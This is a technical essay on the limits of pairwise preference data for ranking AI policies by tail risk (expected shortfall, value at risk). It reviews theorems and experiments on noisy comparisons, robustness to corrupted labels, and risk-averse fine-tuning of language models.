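Suppose an annotator compares every pair of responses, including responses to different prompts, and never makes a mistake. Replacing each loss L with φ(L), where φ is any strictly increasing function, would not change the annotator's answers, because the worse response in each pair would still be worse. Perfect comparisons therefore determine the order of the losses, including ties, but not how far apart they are. Inconsistent answers can supply a scale, but only under an assumption about how losses affect choices, like the one in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026).

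Suppose no harm has a loss of 0, mild harm 1, moderate harm 2 and severe harm 4. Policy A causes moderate harm in 20% of responses and no harm in the rest. Policy B causes severe harm in 5% of responses and mild harm in the rest. With α = 10%, the worst tenth of A's responses all cause moderate harm, so its ES is 2. Half of B's worst tenth cause severe harm and half cause mild harm, so its ES is (5 × 4 + 5 × 1)/10 = 2.5. A second annotator might agree about the order of the four outcomes but give severe harm a loss of only 2.5.

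| Loss for severe harm | ES of A | ES of B | VaR of A | VaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |

The two annotators give the same answer to every comparison, but A has the lower ES for one annotator and B has the lower ES for the other. In general, B has the higher ES when the step from moderate to severe harm is larger than the step from mild to moderate. Comparisons don't reveal the relative size of these steps, so collecting more of them doesn't help determine which has the lower ES.

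Comparisons can determine some ES rankings. A policy that caused severe harm in 5% of responses and moderate harm in the rest would have a higher ES than A on every scale, because its responses are at least as bad as A's at every point in the worst tenth. The ranking depends on the scale when each policy is worse in a different part of the tail. B is worse than A in the worst 5% of outcomes and better in the next 5%, so either policy can have the higher ES, depending on which neighboring levels of harm the scale places far enough apart.

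### Why value at risk keeps its order

VaR moves with the transformation. Since φ(L) ≤ φ(x) exactly when L ≤ x, the same share of outcomes lies at or below the transformed threshold as lay below the original one, and so

VaR_α(φ(L)) = φ(VaR_α(L)).

A policy with a lower VaR than another still has a lower VaR after any such transformation. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proved this for people who choose the action with the best quantile of utility. His proof misses one exception. The formula can fail if losses are continuous and φ jumps exactly at the quantile, but this can't happen with a finite number of harm levels.

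Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) proved in *One axiom to rule them all* that, conversely, quantiles are the only numerical summaries of a distribution that move in this way with every increasing continuous function. Any other summary of the tail will therefore fail for some change of scale.

ES moves with φ when φ(x) = ax + b and a is positive, so the choice of units doesn't matter. The mean is ES at α = 1, and *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) lists these as the only transformations it moves with. The worst possible loss moves with every φ, so perfect comparisons could rank policies by it, although no scoring function can elicit it. Comparisons can't rank policies by ES, even though a scoring function can elicit ES jointly with VaR.

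### Within a prompt, across prompts and between policies

Real preference data contain much less than a full set of comparisons, because annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows the effect on direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward that DPO implies for a response includes a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so the data would be the same if every response to that prompt were worse by the same amount.

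This doesn't matter for averages. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two reward functions rank all models the same way by average reward exactly when they differ by one positive factor and a separate constant for each prompt. But the constants do matter for a tail that pools all prompts. Suppose half of a chatbot's traffic is medical and half is coding. One policy has a loss of 2 in 30% of coding responses, another has a loss of 1 in 30% of medical responses, and all other losses are 0. Then suppose that every medical response carries an extra loss of 10:

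| | Mean | Pooled VaR (10%) | Pooled ES (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding failures | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medical failures | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding failures, extra medical loss | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Medical failures, extra medical loss | 5.15 | 11 | 11 |

The means stay 0.15 apart, but the policies' order by VaR and ES reverses. Comparisons within prompts alone cannot determine even pooled VaR. Liu and colleagues' training objective avoids this problem because it averages the ES of each prompt, and an extra constant for any prompt shifts that average equally for both policies. The objective still depends on the size of the steps between levels of harm.

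Comparing responses to different prompts would let an evaluator sort the whole pool and find the response at its VaR. But these comparisons are harder to make, because an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a wrong drug dose is worse than a script that deletes a folder.

Developers have to choose between whole policies. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always make this choice correctly from comparisons of responses to the same prompt. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers may agree on which response is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them. In the paper's example, one model does better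 on two of three prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2, while the other corrects a dangerous medical error, and that correction is worth 100.

Annotators could instead compare whole models, and their choices would provide information about severity. If mild harm has a loss of 1 and moderate harm a loss of 2, someone who prefers A to B because A has the lower ES must give severe harm a loss above 3. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that an annotator could need weeks to choose between two general-purpose models. Even then, the annotator may never see a failure that happens once in 100,000 responses.

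### How much the missing numbers can cost

Relying on comparisons can lead to much worse results, even when the comparisons are unlimited and free of errors. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. The paper compares this to an election in which queries are the voters and strategies are the candidates. Each query's ranking orders the strategies by the utility of their answers. A model can't distinguish all queries, so training also resembles drawing electoral districts and choosing a winner for each.

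Their simplest example has three queries that the model can't tell apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The losses below, which are 1 minus utility, fit the example:

| Strategy | Loss on query 1 | Loss on query 2 | Loss on query 3 | Total loss | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to it, so RLHF would select strategy A. Strategy C has a much lower total loss but never comes first. If C's loss were 0.9 on every query, all the rankings would stay the same, but A would be the right choice.

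Strategy C resembles a careful policy that accepts a small drawback on every query to avoid a large loss on a few. Such a policy loses most comparisons. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking to check the work and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the experiment measures the penalty for backtracking but not the failures that backtracking prevents. Zhao and colleagues think the problem mainly affects reasoning, and they count safety training among the areas where RLHF has worked.

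Their main theorem covers every pretrained model and every training algorithm that uses only comparisons. For each such pair, there is a utility function under which the best model that training could have produced has an average utility at least order √m times that of the one it did produce, where m is the number of strategies. The theorem assumes that there are far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations. The proof constructs the bad case in four steps.

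1. Divide the queries into about √m groups so that, however the model represents queries internally, each representation contains a similar number from every group. A random division achieves this.
2. Let each group rank a different strategy first and the remaining strategies in a fixed order. Run the training algorithm on these rankings.
3. For each internal representation, find a group whose favorite strategy the trained model rarely uses. With √m groups, there is always one whose favorite the model uses with probability at most 1/√m.
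4. Only now choose the utilities. Give that group nearly all of its utility from its favorite strategy, and make every other group almost indifferent between strategies.

The utilities in step 4 agree with the rankings in step 2, and the algorithm would have produced the same model for any utilities that do. With 100 strategies, and ignoring smaller terms, the trained model has an average utility of about 0.02 and the best model about 0.11. The ratio is large, but the losses differ only slightly, at about 0.98 and 0.89.

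This ratio is usually called distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied it for annotators who disagree with each other. The result of Zhao and colleagues holds even if all annotators agree, which gives less reason to hope that better annotators will solve the problem.

The theorem covers expected utility, which corresponds to ES at α = 1, but not the worst 10% or 1% of responses. The example with mild, moderate and severe harm shows that comparisons are not enough at those levels, though it doesn't give a general bound on how much is lost by relying on them.

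### Asking how much worse

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five annotators, who reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing a response.

In a first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. DPO, which used only the comparisons, selected the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, while a version that used the stated amounts did so in 90.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the version with amounts was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. These two percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent.

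They also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters. When a reward model supplied the true preferences, training on the size of each difference produced an average reward about 50% higher than training on comparisons. With the human data, the gains were smaller and came from a shift in priorities:

| Share of held-out cases where the model favors the better response | DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
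|---|---|---|
| All cases equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

This is fair evidence that people can provide useful information about severity with little extra effort. It is weaker evidence about tail risk, because all these results are averages and none measures the worst 1% of responses. Stated amounts may be least reliable for catastrophes, since few people have ever put a price on one, and a limited budget would cap the answers.

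The amounts also measure only differences between responses to the same prompt, so they don't determine each prompt's constant. These differences are enough to rank models by average reward but not by pooled ES. An evaluator could fix the constants by including a response to every prompt that everyone accepts as harmless and giving it a loss of 0.

A tail average needs fewer numerical grades than this suggests, because comparisons across prompts can identify the worst tenth of responses, and only those need grades. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest having annotators flag especially poor responses. They cite a voting method by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues that adds a small number of numerical ratings to the rankings. The number of ratings grows only with the square of log m, and the method keeps distortion below a constant, though this guarantee is again for expected utility.

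### Settling for value at risk

Developers who have only comparisons could give up on ES and use VaR, a quantile that is also elicitable on its own. Szorenyi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2015) targeted a quantile in *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits*, where the learner receives outcomes that people can compare but not average. A quantile also uses more information than the worst case does. Rostek (2009) notes in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that a rule based only on the worst case takes into account whether an outcome is possible but not how probable it is.

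An evaluator can report VaR without a numerical severity score by publishing the response at the threshold and stating that at most one response in ten is worse. Readers can then judge how severe that response is. Manski also studied a closely related measure, the chance that an outcome is better than a fixed reference point. For a chatbot, this means choosing a reference response and counting how many responses are worse. This count may be enough for a regulator if all the responses worse than the reference are about equally unacceptable.

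The choice of level or reference response can decide the result, however. For policies A and B, the VaR ranking changes twice:

| Worst fraction | VaR of A | VaR of B | Safer by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Moderate | Severe | A |
| From 5% to just below 20% | Moderate | Mild | B |
| 20% or more | None | Mild | A |

B also does better if we count responses worse than a mild harm (5% against A's 20%), but A does better if we count those worse than a moderate harm (0% against B's 5%). The choice between these rankings depends partly on how bad severe harm is.

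VaR at 10% also does not depend on how large the losses beyond its threshold are. Manski acknowledges one form of this weakness, in which two actions tie at the chosen quantile although one is better at some other quantiles and worse at none. He suggests breaking such ties by comparing further quantiles. This wouldn't help with A and B, which are not tied at 10%. Even if the loss from severe harm rose from 4 to 1,000, VaR would still rank B as safer than A. If the loss is 1 for mild harm and 2 for moderate harm, a developer who wrongly chooses A gets an ES less than 0.5 higher than necessary, while one who follows VaR and wrongly chooses B could get an ES higher than necessary by any amount.

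## Recovering severity from noisy, risky or graded comparisons

Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and how consistently they choose one response over another can reveal the size of the gap between the two. A developer who can measure these gaps is not limited to VaR.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

A link function turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that an annotator chooses the better one. An evaluator who knows the link function can invert it to estimate the gap from repeated comparisons of the same pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, the link is the logistic function, so if annotators choose the better response with frequency p over enough comparisons, the gap is about ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, a frequency of 88% implies a gap of about 2.

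In the earlier example, policy A causes moderate harm (a loss of 2) in 20% of responses and no harm in the rest, while policy B causes severe harm in 5% and mild harm (a loss of 1) in the rest. Their ES ranking depends on whether an annotator assigns severe harm a loss of 4 or 2.5. Perfect comparisons can't be used to distinguish these two values. But if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who assigns 4 chooses moderate over severe harm 88% of the time, while one who assigns 2.5 does so only 62% of the time.

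The frequencies leave one constant undetermined, and also the unit of loss if the evaluator doesn't know how noisy annotators are overall. Neither affects an ES ranking, as long as the constant is the same for all responses.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with logistic noise determine the total reward of every possible episode up to one common constant. These noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than noiseless ones. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and doesn't hold for many other kinds.

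*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) turned the idea into a general method for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error. The method keeps one episode as a fixed reference. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new episode, the method checks whether all the reward functions that still fit the data give it nearly the same value. If they don't, annotators compare the episode with the reference many times, and the method inverts the link to get a numerical reward. The amount of human work then depends on how complicated the reward function is rather than on how many episodes the algorithm needs for training.

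### Guarantees for the tail

Wang and colleagues aimed to maximize average reward. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) gave an early guarantee for tail risk. In each round, two policies produce one episode each, and an annotator chooses the better episode. The algorithm assumes that the link is known and that an episode's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It keeps every reward function and model of the environment that still fits the data, and discards policies that can't be the best under any of them. It then runs the two remaining policies whose values could differ most.

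The guarantee limits regret, defined here as the total amount, over K rounds, by which the ES of the policies used exceeds the lowest possible ES. This limit grows in proportion to √K/α, so the bound on the average excess per round shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√K). Reaching the same average guarantee at α = 1% takes 100 times as many rounds as at α = 10%. In simulations of a task with four states and six steps, regret first grew in proportion to the number of rounds and then more slowly.

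*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, by Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai, improves the dependence on α and allows for false labels. After each episode, an annotator compares it once with a fixed reference episode, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the K labels. Because the reference never changes, the unknown constant is the same for every policy.

Planning for ES is harder than planning for the average because the best next action can depend on the losses so far. Ni and Lai use the same formula as before, v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/α. For a given threshold v, the agent tries to minimize the expected amount by which its total loss L exceeds v at the end of the episode. Ordinary planning methods work once the agent's state includes v minus the losses so far. An outer search finds the best v.

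For example, suppose v is 5 and the agent has already lost 4. It can choose a certain loss of 1 or a coin flip between losing 0 and 1.8. The coin flip has the lower average loss, 0.9, but its total loss exceeds v by 0.4 on average, so the agent takes the certain loss. If the agent had lost only 1, neither choice could bring its total loss above v.

The algorithm plans optimistically, using the most favorable reward function that still fits the data. It also gives less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar kinds of episode, where one false label could distort the estimate most. It sets each weight before seeing the label. When the agent knows how its environment responds to actions, the regret is at most of the order

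(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of unknown reward weights and κ is the lowest slope of the link over the gaps that can occur. With honest labels, only the first term remains, and moving from α = 10% to 1% takes ten times as many episodes for the same average guarantee, compared with 100 times in *RA-PbRL*. The cost of each reversed label is proportional to 1/α, because a single episode in the tail can count up to 1/α times as much as it would in an average.

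The second term becomes a serious problem if false labels keep arriving at a constant rate. If 1% of labels are false and α is also 1%, this term alone adds d/κ to the average regret per episode, however long training lasts. That is no better than the trivial limit set by the range of the rewards. The tail guarantee therefore requires false labels to be much rarer than tail outcomes.

If the agent must also learn how its environment responds, another term proportional to 1/α appears, because ES can magnify an error in a probability by a factor of 1/α. For example, a loss of 1 with probability p ≤ α has an ES of p/α, so with α = 1%, an error of 0.001 in p changes ES by 0.1.

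Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a two-step task with nine possible controllers and four final outcomes. They used α = 20% and 6,000 episodes, and ran ten trials for each of four strategies for choosing which 20 labels to reverse. The baseline method allowed for false labels but gave every comparison the same weight.

| Environment | Total regret, weighted comparisons | Total regret, equal weights |
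|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Learned during training | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

Each range covers the averages for the four strategies. Weighting cut regret by about half in the known environment and about 40% in the other. A third method, which ignored the possibility of false labels, sometimes had lower regret, but its stated uncertainty was wrong. With 80 reversed labels, its confidence set failed to contain the true reward function throughout training in every trial. The simulated annotators' labels followed the logistic link exactly before some were reversed, so the experiment is good evidence about the algorithm but doesn't show how people choose.

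### Large gaps need intermediate responses

The logistic link is almost flat at large gaps, which makes catastrophes hard to measure. If annotators choose the worse response with probability p, the standard error of the gap estimated from n comparisons of one pair is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). For a gap of 10, they choose the worse response only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 comparisons. Even then, there is a 37% chance that no one chooses the worse response, which makes the estimated gap infinite.

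Measuring the same distance in smaller steps is far cheaper:

| Number of steps | Gap per step | Comparisons for a standard error of 1 in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 5 | about 600 |
| 4 | 2.5 | about 230 |
| 5 | 2 | about 240 |
| 10 | 1 | about 510 |

This ladder works only if someone can supply responses of intermediate severity. Episodes in which an agent destroys one file, ten files or a whole disk are easy to construct, but the steps between a refusal and working weapon instructions are harder to define. Wang and colleagues let annotators compare only episodes that the algorithm has produced, because artificial ones may be hard to judge. A fairly safe model rarely produces the more severe responses, so a developer would have to get them from another source, such as a less safe model.

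A fixed reference also conflicts with the ladder, because each response is compared only with the reference. A reference halfway up the severity scale would split a gap of 10 into two gaps of 5. Ni and Lai's linear reward lets the algorithm combine evidence from different episodes, which may help further. But their bound still contains 1/κ, which is about 5 if the largest gap from the reference is 1 and about 22,000 if it is 10.

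In RA-PbRL, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with the standard logistic link, annotators would choose the worst possible episode over the best one 27% of the time. That is hard to believe if the worst episode is a catastrophe. A steeper link would make the choices more realistic, but it would also be nearly flat at the largest reward gaps.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument for a ladder. It defines a dataset's connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons determine the reward differences that matter in later use. Its bound on the error in the estimated differences is inversely proportional to connectivity. In one simulation, drawing the losing responses mainly from either the very worst or the very best available lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably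 went with poor accuracy.

They also found some support in real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The models trained on two datasets that emphasize safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, ranked 74.0% and 74.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78.4% for the better-connected SHP dataset. This test measures only the order of responses, and a model can order them correctly while badly misestimating large gaps between them.

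### When the link is wrong

A small error in the assumed link can hide most of a catastrophe's severity. Suppose annotators follow the logistic link except that they click the wrong button 1% of the time. They then choose the better response at most 99% of the time, however large the gap in loss. An evaluator who assumes the logistic link will never infer a gap above ln 99 (about 4.6), so losses of 10 and 1,000 above the reference look the same.

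The ladder also reduces the error caused by slips. With the same 1% of slips, a step of 2 is estimated as 1.93, and five such steps add up to about 9.6, close to the true 10. A direct comparison of the two ends gives an estimate of 4.6. No set of hidden rewards fits both results, so the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these data.

Pukdee and colleagues show that standard training in such a case finds the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. "Closest" means the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions. In the example with slips, if half the comparisons are direct and the other half are spread evenly over the five steps, the fitted gap is about 7.8. The inferred severity therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare.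 In most datasets severe responses are rare, so they have little influence on the fit.

More data doesn't correct this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 simulated comparisons. When the Bradley-Terry model was correct, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points. When it was wrong, the error was still 6.6 points, even though the learned rewards had moved close to the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards.

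They also give a sufficient condition for the model to fit, which is that the winning and losing responses to a given prompt are drawn independently of each other. A developer who creates the winning response by editing the losing one is likely to violate this condition.

Disagreement may also reflect ignorance rather than closeness. Annotators who can't tell a correct drug dose from a dangerous one split almost evenly between them, and any increasing link turns that split into a small gap. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi similarly doubt that noise is informative about reasoning tasks.

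Wang and colleagues prove that if the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even when there are only two candidate links. The same can happen with ES. Suppose one annotator gives severe harm a loss of 2.5 and follows the logistic link, while another gives it 2.8 and follows a different increasing link. For some choice of the second link, both annotators have the same choice frequencies for every pair of harms. At α = 8%, policy A has an ES of 2 for both annotators, but policy B has a lower ES for the first (1.94) and a higher one for the second (2.13).

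At α = 10%, however, this ranking doesn't require the exact link. B has the higher ES when the step from moderate to severe harm is larger than the step from mild to moderate. If choices depend only on the gap, through the same increasing link for all pairs, annotators are more consistent on the larger step. Under the same assumption, an evaluator can build a whole scale without knowing the exact link by finding a series of intermediate responses in which annotators choose each over the next 88% of the time. The steps are equal in size because the choice rates are equal.

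Some training methods don't assume a link. In a synthetic test in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO got worse as the true link moved away from the logistic one, while one of these methods performed best throughout. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) estimates only which of two policies has the higher expected reward. That is enough to improve expected reward step by step, but it doesn't give the size of any difference, and a policy with a higher expected reward can have a worse tail.

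### Why an impossibility remains under Bradley-Terry noise

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi extended their impossibility theorem to noisy comparisons, which seems to contradict the guarantees above. In their version, an annotator chooses response 1 over response 2 with probability

u₁/(u₁ + u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two responses. This too is a Bradley-Terry model, but the frequencies reveal the ratio of two utilities instead of their difference. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by 0.1 doesn't change any choice between responses to that query.

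Suppose a model must use the same strategy, A or B, for two equally common queries. Annotators choose A's response 90% of the time on query 1 and B's response 90% of the time on query 2. The utilities could be 0.9 and 0.1 on either query, or 0.09 and 0.01. With losses equal to 1 minus utility, two of the possibilities are:

| Higher stakes on | Strategy | Loss on query 1 | Loss on query 2 | Mean | ES (10%) |
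|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | A | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.545 | 0.99 |
| Query 1 | B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.905 | 0.91 |
| Query 2 | A | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.91 |
| Query 2 | B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.545 | 0.99 |

The choice frequencies are the same in both cases, but the better strategy changes, whether judged by the mean or the ES. The theorem uses a larger version of this example. Like the noiseless theorem, it covers every pretrained model and training algorithm, but the trained model can now fall short by a factor of at least order m, the number of strategies, instead of √m. The noiseless factor is smaller because that theorem also holds when every query has the same total utility, while the noisy version needs some queries to have much higher stakes than others.

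The theorem and the guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| | RA-PbRL | Ni and Lai | Zhao, Dai and Awasthi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices depend on | Reward differences | Reward differences | Utility ratios |
| Annotators compare | Two episodes from the same start | Each episode with one fixed reference | Two responses to the same query |
| Unlimited data leave open | One constant | One constant | A separate scale for each query |
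| Form of the reward | Linear in known features | Linear in known features | Any utilities from 0 to 1 |
| The policy can distinguish | Every history | Every state and remaining budget | Far fewer situations than there are queries |
| Goal | ES or another tail measure | ES | Average utility |

The separate scale for each query matters most. If annotators also compared responses to different queries by the same ratio rule, only one common scale would remain unknown, and it wouldn't affect any ranking. Even with logistic noise, a developer who compares responses only within each prompt still lacks a constant for each prompt, so pooled ES remains undetermined. The guarantees of RA-PbRL and of Ni and Lai avoid this problem because all their episodes start from the same situation. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a fixed reference would be a single response to a single prompt, which annotators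 would have to compare with responses to every other prompt.

No comparison data can settle the choice between differences and ratios, because the logistic rule for a loss of L gives exactly the same probabilities as the ratio rule for a severity of e^L. In the earlier example, the annotator gives mild, moderate and severe harm losses of 1, 2 and 2.5, so policy A has an ES of 2 and policy B has an ES of 1.75. If the true severities are e¹, e² and e^2.5, A has an ES of 7.39 and B has an ES of 7.45, which reverses the ranking. A perfect fit to the Bradley-Terry model supports both scales equally. The opposing view is therefore correct only if noise depends on differences in loss, and a developer has to justify that assumption with something other than comparisons.

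### Choices between gambles

Choices between gambles can provide a scale without any assumption about noise. An annotator could choose between a certain moderate harm, which is the worst tenth of policy A, and a coin flip between severe and mild harm, which is the worst tenth of policy B. If the annotator compares gambles by expected loss, choosing the certain harm means that severe harm has a loss above 3 and that B has the higher ES at α = 10%. An evaluator can find the loss of severe harm by changing the odds until the annotator is indifferent. Indifference at a one-in-three chance of severe harm implies a loss of 4.

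In general, choices between gambles determine losses up to an additive constant and a positive factor. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this result, and Skalse and colleagues apply it to reward learning. Neither the constant nor the factor affects ES rankings. However, the gambles must include responses to different prompts, or each prompt will again have its own constant.

The result assumes that annotators judge gambles by their expected loss. If an annotator is already cautious about bad outcomes, their answers will exaggerate severity, and taking the ES of the inferred losses then counts the caution twice. Suppose an annotator thinks severe harm has a loss of 3, so that A and B both have an ES of 2, but judges every gamble by the average loss in its worst half. The annotator is then indifferent between guaranteed moderate harm and a one-in-four chance of severe harm with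 mild harm otherwise. An evaluator who assumes expected loss infers from this that severe harm has a loss of 5 and that B has an ES of 3.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the loss is meant to measure. If it represents the annotator's whole attitude to risk, the developer should minimize its mean, because the loss already includes the annotator's caution. If it represents only how bad each outcome is, ES makes sense, but gambles are a poor way to measure that loss. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices and payments from a fixed budget as methods for future work on language models.

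### Measuring the strength of a preference

Asking people directly how strong a preference is avoids gambles, and some signals of strength take no extra work to collect. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested three signals: how long annotators take to decide, how many of them agree, and whether they call their preference slight or clear. People often decide faster when a preference is strong, but some annotators are quicker than others, so ResponseRank can rank comparisons by strength within a group, such as those by one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward.

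The method uses only the order of the strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under suitable assumptions, the order of utility differences alone determines utility up to an added constant and a positive factor. Those assumptions again require enough intermediate outcomes.

On simulated data, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using agreement between annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. Using the preference strength that annotators stated raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times were not useful. The annotators also had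 to answer other questions, which may have obscured how long they spent on the choice itself.

These results show that strength signals can improve a reward model, but not that the model has learned how severe the worst responses are. In the simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues could compare the learned gaps with the true ones. Real data don't include the true gaps, so the benchmark measures only whether the model scores the right response higher.

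The signals in MultiPref are also too coarse to measure severity in the tail. Under the logistic link, four annotators all choose the better response 82% of the time when the gap is 3 and almost always when it is 10, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence of which gap it is. A label of "clear" likewise covers a wide range of gaps. To estimate ES, a developer would need finer ratings at the severe end of the scale, where annotators now give the same answer for very different harms.

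## What fine-tuning against the worst outcomes has achieved

Developers have trained language models against the tail without fine-grained severity ratings, by treating a learned reward model's scores as losses. In most published experiments, the tail of those scores improved, often without making the average much worse. There is much less evidence that the models' worst responses became less harmful, because few experiments measured harm with anything except the training score.

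### How the training picks its worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted RLHF to the tail. Their method, RA-RLHF, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on good examples, so that it sometimes responds well even to difficult prompts.
2. Obtain a reward model. They used existing classifiers of sentiment and toxicity.
3. Draw a batch of 128 prompts, generate one response to each, and score the responses.
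4. Keep only the responses with the worst scores.
5. Update the model on those responses, with a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1, and go back to step 3.

The share of responses kept in step 4 shrinks gradually, because a model that trains only on failures from the start may never learn what a good response looks like. In one experiment with α = 40%, training used the whole batch for the first 30 of 194 rounds. It then kept fewer responses each round, and only the worst 52 of 128 in the last ten.

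In the basic form of the update, a response with loss Lᵢ above the threshold v changes the model's parameters in the direction

−(Lᵢ − v)/(αB) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where B is the batch size and π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives response yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. The update makes each selected response less likely, in proportion to how far its loss exceeds v.

The update compares the loss of each selected response with v, so if the losses are 8, 9 and 10 and v is 7, all three responses become less likely. If it compared them with their own average of 9 instead, the response with a loss of 8 would become more likely, although it is one of the worst in the batch. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tried such an update on deliberately bad samples in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Their model quickly learned to give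 bad responses that weren't quite the worst.

RA-RLHF ranks responses to different prompts together, so it can devote most updates to a narrow class of prompts that reliably fail. Liu and colleagues instead sampled 32 responses to each of eight prompts and trained a small network to predict a separate threshold for each prompt. They also made α an input to the model, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training.

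### How much the scores improved

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to finish movie reviews positively and to continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. The table gives the average loss on the most difficult prompts, with the classifiers' scores reversed so that lower is better:

| Model | Movie reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
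| Original GPT-2 | 2.61 | −0.35 | −1.66 |
| After step 1 | 2.47 | −0.53 | −1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | −1.69 | −2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | 0.44 | −2.06 | −2.83 |

Ordinary RLHF accounts for 64% to 84% of the total improvement after step 1, and risk aversion accounts for the rest. The last two rows are averages over three training runs. On movie reviews, the runs varied so much (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51) that the gap between the two methods could be due to chance, but the gaps on the other two tasks are clear.

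Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary good text better, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on movie reviews. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the loss on difficult prompts fell from 1.51 to 1.11 and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0.

RA-RLHF also had a better average score over all prompts in that run, which is odd because ordinary RLHF is the method that optimizes the average. RA-RLHF may have moved the model further from its starting point. The settings that Chaudhary and colleagues compared fit this explanation, since lowering α from 40% to 20% improved the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Separating the effect of risk aversion from that of more training pressure would require comparing models that had drifted equally far.

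These figures also aren't expected shortfall. Chaudhary and colleagues scored the prompts to find the difficult ones, then averaged the scores of the responses to those prompts. A terrible response to an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't count, and good responses to a difficult prompt can offset a terrible one.

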